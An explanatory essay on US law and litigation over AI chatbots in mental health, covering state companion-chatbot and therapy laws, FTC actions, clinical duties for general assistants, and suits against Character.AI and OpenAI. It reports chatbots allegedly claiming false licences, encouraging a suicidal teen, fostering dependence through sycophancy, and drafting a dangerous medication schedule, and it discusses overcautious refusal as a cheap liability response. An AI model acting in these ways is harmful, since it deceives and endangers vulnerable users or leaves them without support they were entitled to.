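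The laws also require reminders that the user is talking to AI. New York requires them at least every three hours for all users, while California requires three-hour reminders only for minors. California's law, SB 243, also makes companies report on how they handle suicidal users, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed AB 1064, a separate bill to protect children from companion chatbots.

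Rhode Island will require companies to tell its Attorney General how often their crisis protocols activate. That figure could easily mislead, because it doesn't show how many activations were false alarms or how many suicidal users the chatbot missed.

It is less clear which general assistants these laws cover. MultiState notes that most exempt virtual assistants and other systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship, and that several cover a chatbot only if it asks unprompted emotional or personal questions. California's definition includes systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which could describe ChatGPT. Ash, which has repeated personal conversations with users, might also qualify in some states. A supervised CBT service is less like a companion, but a broad definition could still cover it.

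### California's vetoed therapy bill

California came close to adding a therapy law like Illinois's. An early version of SB 903 would have prohibited anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). In its own analysis, *SB 903* (2026), the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee was concerned about chatbots that claimed to be licensed doctors or psychologists despite recent legislation against this.

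The final bill also affected therapists' ordinary work. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that an AI could, for instance, score a mental health questionnaire, but interpreting the result required professional judgement. LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records votes of 74–1 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate.

Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He signed AB 1979, which keeps professional judgement with clinicians, but vetoed AB 2575, which addressed protection for clinicians who override an algorithm's advice. California therefore regulates companion chatbots but does not have a broad ban on AI therapy like the one in Illinois.

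### Enforcement under older laws

The most important enforcement case so far relies on a law that predates chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under the state's Medical Practice Act. One of its chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and invented a Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that the company itself practised medicine without a licence. It wants a court order to stop this, and it doesn't have to prove that a patient was hurt to seek one. No court had ruled that the company broke the law as of Manatt Health's mid-2026 account.

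If Pennsylvania wins, other states could use their existing licensing laws against chatbots. But the fake licence number makes this case unusually easy. It would be much harder to show that ChatGPT practises medicine when it suggests a breathing exercise without claiming to be a doctor.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It has already used this power against DoNotPay, which advertised an AI "robot lawyer" that it claimed could replace a licensed professional. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay hadn't tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that the FTC finalised in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. A chatbot company that advertised results as good as a therapist's could face a similar case in any state.

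This power is less useful against a general assistant that makes no mental health claims, although the FTC can still argue that a practice is unfair. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven makers of general assistants or companion apps, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The agency can demand this information for a study without alleging that a company broke the law, and the orders don't impose new safety rules.

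### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress could pass a federal law that overrides many of these state laws, which is called pre-emption, but it hasn't done so. Epstein Becker Green's *AI legislation 2026 legislative wrap up* (2026) reported in August that there was no comprehensive federal AI law and that pre-emption was unlikely in the near term.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The order doesn't cancel any state law. The department supported a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which Colorado then replaced with a narrower one. By mid-2026, Manatt Health had found no other action by the department under the order.

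The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would pre-empt state laws on the development of AI models. Most therapy laws would probably survive because they regulate services and advertising. Nevada's ban on "specifically programmed" systems looks more vulnerable because it concerns how developers build them.

Some clinicians' groups have asked FDA to lead in setting uniform national rules. Until Congress or FDA sets them, a company with one therapy app has to adapt it to each state's law or block users in states where it is illegal.

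## Which clinical duties a general assistant should carry

Device and licensing laws mostly control who may sell or advertise therapy, and they leave open what duties OpenAI has to someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and ends up writing about wanting to die. A therapist in that situation would have clear duties, and some clinicians, researchers and lawyers want the makers of general assistants to accept them too. Some of these duties would barely affect users, but others could require them to give up their anonymity.

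### Competence, honesty and consent

Therapists must be trained for the problems they treat and refer patients elsewhere when they aren't. For software, competence would mean passing tests on the conversations it is likely to have. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues that safety depends on the task. A mistake in a medication list, for example, carries different risks from a wrong time zone in an appointment. A general assistant has no defined task, so no test can cover everything it does. But its maker could pick the most dangerous conversations, such as those about suicide, mania or stopping a medication, and test every new version on them, since a newer version can do worse. In Stamatis and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gave more harmful replies than GPT-5. The main drawback for users would be slower releases, unless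 the company responded to poor results by making the model refuse to discuss those subjects.

Therapists also may not invent qualifications. A chatbot can meet this duty by telling users that it is software and never claiming a licence. Alison Darcy, who founded Woebot's maker, writes in the same collection that Woebot constantly reminded users that it was a robot, with details such as its robot friends and its habit of drinking too much hot oil when stressed. It also told users that it wasn't a crisis service and that nobody would read their messages in real time. Being honest about these things is easy, and there is no good reason to exempt a general assistant from it.

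Informed consent is harder to transfer. Before treatment begins, a therapist explains what it involves, its risks and alternatives, and when they would have to break confidentiality. A general assistant has no such starting point, because someone may accept the terms of service to write a cover letter and mention their depression a year later. A full consent form in the middle of a panic attack would probably make people close the app, but a two-sentence notice when someone first brings up their mental health could explain that the assistant isn't a clinician and who might read the conversation.

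### Confidentiality and privilege

A therapist must keep what patients say private, except in cases such as serious danger. Legal privilege separately lets a patient keep those conversations out of evidence in court. The US Supreme Court recognised this privilege for psychotherapy in federal cases in 1996. When a person confides in ChatGPT, the company's privacy policy applies, but therapist's privilege does not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that such conversations should have protection like a therapist's.

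In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Strict confidentiality would prevent such reviews, but they are also one of the best ways to find out whether a model is failing suicidal users. The audit that found three misses by Ash depended on psychologists reading real conversations. Asking permission and removing names would be a reasonable compromise, though people's life stories can still identify them.

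Privilege would protect users but could harm other people. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying she was in danger from an ex-boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. A San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A broad privilege might have kept those logs from her. Under a narrower one, covering only conversations in which users sought emotional support, someone would have to read a conversation to decide whether it qualified, and many conversations mix support with other things.

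### Acting on danger

When a patient mentions suicide, a therapist asks whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, then responds according to the risk, from agreeing on a safety plan to arranging a hospital admission. A general assistant can ask the same questions and offer a crisis line. To send help, its maker would also need to know who the user is and where they are. A full clinical duty could therefore require the maker to verify every user's identity, including those who don't use the assistant for emotional support.

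Requiring staff to request emergency visits for users in immediate danger would also lead to many visits. OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If staff judged just 1% of them to be in immediate danger, they would have to request over 10,000 visits a week. Some people would respond by hiding their suicidal thoughts, since fear of this kind of consequence is already one reason people confide in a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but that it might refer imminent threats to other people.

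The duty to protect other people comes from the case of Tatiana Tarasoff. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he planned to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tarasoff. Campus police questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental health professional who has good reason to believe a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which can include a warning or a call to the police (Fortune, 2026). Most American states now recognise some version of this duty.

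Lawfare considers whether the Tarasoff duty to protect potential victims should extend to AI companies, and describes the duty as adaptable to new relationships but limited by the nature of each one. What the company knows also matters. A program that flags one message among millions doesn't give OpenAI the kind of knowledge the Berkeley psychologist in Tarasoff had, but the company comes much closer to it when an employee reads the conversation and thinks the user may kill someone.

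Lawsuits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of failing to alert the police. According to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm behind some of them, OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police about the shooter's conversations and closed the account instead. The shooter then allegedly opened a second account and carried on. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police, and Altman has apologised publicly.

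A duty that starts when trained staff confirm a specific threat would be narrow enough for a company to follow. However, the company could avoid the duty by never letting staff read conversations, so the rule would also have to require some review. Strangers might then read the conversations of people who are only raging about an ex-husband or writing a crime novel.

### Boundaries, continuity and reporting harm

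Therapists must not become their patients' lovers or business partners, and they shouldn't encourage patients to need them indefinitely. For a general assistant, the equivalent would be to avoid flattery, romance with distressed users, and pleas to stay when someone says goodnight. Moderately warm models produced the strongest attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so this duty may require a company to make its product less likeable. An assistant shouldn't copy the 50-minute limit on therapy sessions, though, because many people use chatbots when no one else is available.

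A therapist who stops seeing a patient must give notice and help them find other care, but software companies often change or withdraw a product overnight. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lawyers for families suing the company worried about the effect on teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. A company that had to keep old models running couldn't quickly withdraw a harmful one. A duty to give notice and help users find other support, with an exception for emergencies, would avoid most of this conflict between continuity and safety.

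Clinicians must also report suspected child abuse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that chatbots acting as therapists have no such obligation. If a 13-year-old tells ChatGPT that her stepfather hits her, a report could get her help. But she might be writing a short story, or the report could reach the authorities before she is ready to talk to them. Helping her write a message to a teacher she trusts would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't protect her if she never sent it.

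Makers of medical devices have a different reporting duty, which covers harm to their own users. Darcy describes Woebot's system for this. A committee with an outside physician as chair reviewed safety events, and staff had 24 hours to report serious ones. Woebot talked with more than 1.5 million people, and the company detected no serious adverse events. This is less reassuring than it sounds. At the American suicide rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, a group of that size would have about four suicides a week:

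$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{14}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{52} \approx 4$$

Even if each person had used Woebot for only a week, some would probably have died that week, most likely for reasons unrelated to the app. The company had no way of finding out about most of these deaths. A general assistant's maker would have the same problem, so a duty to report known harms would produce a large undercount unless researchers could link chat histories to health records with users' permission.

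### Being answerable

A patient can complain to a therapist's licensing board or sue for malpractice. Torous and Cipriani (2025) write in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that as of August 2025 no chatbot was willing to take medical or legal responsibility for treating patients with a mental illness. A program can't lose a licence or pay damages, so the responsibility has to rest with a company or a person. Craven (2025) reports in *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* that Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association wants it to rest with developers, "not just the providers".

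Official approval could make it harder to hold companies accountable. At the FDA's November 2025 committee meeting, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that companies might use an authorisation to defend themselves when harmed consumers sought redress. Stronger accountability would mean higher prices or more refusals for users, but at present people harmed by a chatbot may bear the whole burden themselves.

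### The argument that assistants inherit a clinician's duties

The case for applying all of these duties to general assistants has three premises:

1. Duties follow from what someone does for another person, whatever they call it.
2. General assistants do a clinician's work for many users.
3. Their makers know this.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the makers owe those users what a clinician would owe them. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman comes close to this view in the Academy's collection, arguing that mental health interventions should face the same ethical and legal requirements whether or not they use AI. Researchers at the institute Data & Society support the second premise. They found that language models regularly function as mental health tools regardless of their labels (*Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*,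 Singh, Vecchione and colleagues, 2025).

The first premise is partly right. Someone who performs surgery in a garage can't escape a surgeon's duties by calling it a hobby. But clinicians' duties also depend on accepting someone as a patient. A psychologist who comforts a stranger on a train does something therapeutic without becoming that stranger's therapist. Clinicians are also able to fulfil their duties because they know their patients' names, can speak to relatives in an emergency and can arrange a hospital bed.

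Some people use a general assistant as they would use a therapist, but most conversations aren't like that. A person who asks ChatGPT every evening to challenge their depressive thoughts is using it much as they would use a therapist, while someone complaining about a delayed train is not. This supports duties that begin when a conversation becomes clinical, rather than treating every user as a patient. Often it is unclear, even to the user, when a conversation has become clinical.

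The third premise is the strongest, because OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users are in danger. Knowing that some users are suicidal is a good reason to build and test safeguards for everyone, and can justify a duty to do so. But a duty to intervene requires knowing that a particular user is in danger at that moment.

Even if all three premises are granted, it doesn't follow that a general assistant should carry every clinical duty, because each duty exists for its own reason. Clinicians must be competent partly because patients can't easily judge the quality of their care, and that is just as true of ChatGPT's users. Clinicians must report abuse partly because they see children in person and can judge what they see, which is much less true of ChatGPT. It makes more sense to consider each duty separately and ask whether the reason for it applies to a general assistant.

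### Friends, self-help books and helplines

Many people give emotional support without a clinician's duties. Friends don't take notes or assess risk with a checklist, and self-help writers aren't sued for failing to notice that a reader was suicidal. It seems unfair to impose those duties on software that gives the same advice.

But a general assistant differs from a friend or a book in important ways. Friends know the person and can come over. They also don't talk to hundreds of millions of people, so their bad habits can't harm thousands of them. A book gives every reader the same text, so it can't encourage one reader's particular delusion over 300 messages. Unlike a friend, a company can also measure how often its product fails.

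Helpline volunteers are a better comparison for a general assistant than psychologists are. They usually have no clinical licence, but they train, work under supervision and follow rules about emergencies. They can often let callers remain anonymous. An organisation can therefore have substantial duties to people in distress without having all the duties of a psychologist.

A more serious objection is that strict duties could leave people without support. If OpenAI faced a clinician's liability for every sad conversation, the cheapest response would be to end such conversations. Plain GPT-4 did much the same in Sahab and colleagues' trial when it recommended a professional whom few of the women could have reached. Terms of service may also protect a company without making anyone safer. Torous and Cipriani cite those for Ash, which bar people in crisis from using the chatbot even though its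 developers trained it to recognise suicide risk.

Darcy supports strong safety oversight but found that it clashed with the pace of AI development. She argues that when doing the right thing is too slow and expensive, companies may be tempted to act as if they weren't regulated. Holly Dubois, another contributor to the Academy's collection, points out that more than half of American counties have no access to a psychiatrist. Kleinman would nevertheless restrict AI tools for people with psychotic disorders or a risk of suicide. To enforce such a restriction, a general assistant would have to find out who these people are, and it might then turn them away.

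One reply is to write the duty so that needless refusal also breaches it. A company would then have to show that its assistant can discuss the suicide of a user's brother and can also recognise when the user is at risk. In an interview with Clegg in *Feasible but Fragile*, the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous also rejects the idea that standards hold back progress, arguing that without them companies will compete on engagement and marketing instead of safety. His team is working with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a patient and family organisation, on benchmarks that reflect what patients hope for and fear. The project will begin with chatbots designed for mental health, so it may take longer to help people who confide in ChatGPT.

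### Duties that grow

Several proposals fall between no clinical duties and all of them, in which the duties increase with some factor. One explanation for the disagreement, from *The Debate That Arrived Too Late*, is that clinicians who treat severe illness and public health workers who think about whole populations each describe their own part of the field accurately but mistake it for all of it. A rule suited to a psychiatric ward would be absurd for a chat about exam nerves, and a rule suited to that chat would be dangerous on the ward.

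Barron would increase duties with risk, so that software used for dangerous tasks gets more scrutiny than software that books appointments. Trainum similarly wants safeguards for the lowest-risk tools and restrictions on high-risk ones. This approach suits suicide prevention well, because an assistant's responses can become more careful as a user's messages become more worrying. But it works only if the software detects the risk, and people often hint at suicidal thoughts or hide them.

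Others would base a tool's duties on what its maker claims it can do. Nicholas Jacobson sees a critical role for regulators, particularly when companies make therapeutic claims, and wants companies to have evidence from trials before they can make them. Like the claims test in device law, this rule is better at requiring proof of benefit than at protecting someone in danger. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association avoids this problem by asking for clear, enforceable standards for all these digital tools, including apps sold as entertainment.

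Duties could also grow with the length of the relationship. After six months of nightly conversations, an assistant with a memory may have stored more about a user than their doctor knows, and the user may rely on it. Data & Society's researchers describe patterns of dependence that look very different from people's use of older digital health devices. A long relationship is a good reason for duties about boundaries and notice, but its length is a poor measure of danger, since someone can be suicidal in their first conversation. A rule based on length could also tempt a company to delete an assistant's memory to avoid responsibility.

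These approaches are compatible because they suit different duties. How an assistant responds to danger should depend mainly on the level of risk, how much proof of benefit its maker needs should depend on what the maker claims, and how carefully it handles attachment and endings should depend on how long the person uses it.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Courts may impose some of these duties without deciding whether a chatbot is a clinician. Most of the private suits rely on ordinary product liability and negligence law. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to meet it.

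The best-known early case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had held sexualised conversations with a character on the platform. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service and that users had a constitutional right to receive its speech. In 2025 the federal judge let much of the case proceed. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech. The ruling came before any trial, and Mondaq describes the question of whether the chatbot is a product as still open.

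In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit, along with suits from families in Colorado, Texas and New York, so no jury heard her case. Nolan reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or seek to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The families may have received compensation, but the case left other courts with little guidance on what a chatbot company owes its users.

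#### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed what their lawyers at Edelson PC call the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. Seven more suits followed that November, with claims including assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases to be coordinated. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December.

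One of the newest lawsuits against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). The suit alleges that when Mathias wrote about suicide, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The alleged failures closely resemble breaches of a therapist's duty to act on danger, although the family's lawyers present them as failures of design and care.

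OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which could exempt it from strict product liability. That question was still central to the cases in December. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. Section 230 applies less clearly to a chatbot than to a social network, because the chatbot's maker trained the system that writes the replies.

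If the plaintiffs win on product liability, companies could have to add safeguards that closely resemble clinical duties. To prove a design defect, plaintiffs often show that a safer design was feasible. A rival chatbot or the company's own earlier model could be useful evidence if it handled the same messages better. Plaintiffs can more easily challenge features that people chose, such as the rules for when ChatGPT ends a conversation, than a particular harmful sentence, which nobody programmed.

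Causation may be the hardest part to prove. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among roughly 800 million users, ChatGPT's approximate weekly audience in late 2025, that would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone:

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000$$

A death soon after a conversation therefore isn't proof that the conversation caused it. Chat logs are much better evidence, because a jury can read whether ChatGPT discouraged a person or helped them. If better or worse safeguards changed the same figure by 1%, the difference would be about 720 deaths a year.

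#### Violence, false claims and medical advice

Cases about violence test a duty like Tarasoff's more directly. In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI told a federal court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument about knowledge because they say staff had flagged the shooter's account. British Columbia has joined them in suing. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September 2026 to dismiss the victims' and families' suits. The law professor Colin Doyle, whom LMU quotes, says American law generally disfavours making a company responsible for other people's independent actions. In April 2026, a judge refused to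 dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI created dependence. If they succeed, a company that never claimed to offer therapy could still owe users truthful claims about safety.

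Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes at least one private suit that makes a claim about clinical licensing. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Writing a detailed medication schedule for one patient seems far more like a doctor's work than comforting someone after a bad day, so a win for her parents might not extend to emotional support.

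### One night under three sets of duties

Suppose a man has used a general assistant for months to apply for jobs, and his account is under a nickname. At 1.40 a.m. he writes, "Another rejection. Honestly, everyone would be fine without me." The table shows what might happen next if the assistant's maker had no special duties, duties that grew with risk, or all the duties of a clinician.

| | No duties | Graded duties | Full duties |
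|---|---|---|---|
| Before he writes | He accepts the terms of service | Same | He also gives his real name, address and consent to treatment |
| The first message | The reply depends on what the company chose to train | The assistant asks directly whether he is thinking of suicide | It also makes a full risk assessment and keeps a clinical record |
| He has suicidal thoughts but no plan | He may get good support or a sympathetic reply that agrees with him | It keeps talking, offers a crisis line and helps him write to his brother | A clinician also reviews the conversation and arranges follow-up |
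| He plans to act tonight | Still depends on the company's choices | It urges him to call for help, offers to connect him to a person and refuses dangerous requests | A clinician can send emergency services to his address |
| The next day | Nothing further | If he returns, it asks how he is | A clinician contacts him |

A user might still be fine if a general assistant had no clinical duties. OpenAI has already trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users, and it has a reputation to protect. But the user would have no assurance that the next version would respond as well, and little recourse if it responded badly.

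Full clinical duties would help most if the user intended to act that night and wouldn't call anyone himself. But they would also require him to give his name and address months earlier, when he only wanted help with a CV. If he had known that a clinician might send the police, he might have written only about the rejection. Graded duties that leave the call for help to the user could also fail people. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother is suing OpenAI over the death of her daughter, who had confided in the chatbot.

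The choice depends partly on how many people full duties would save and how many they would deter from mentioning suicide. Suppose that, for every 1,000 people in this man's position, emergency visits would save two lives, but fear of those visits would stop 200 people from mentioning suicide. The visits would do more harm than good if talking to the assistant would have saved more than two of those 200. Nobody has measured either number for a general assistant.

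Graded duties are the better default while that is unknown, because they improve the reply without making every user identifiable. The assistant could also let users choose an emergency contact in advance. If the man had named his brother, the company could have alerted the brother at 1.40 a.m. without knowing the man's address or calling the police.
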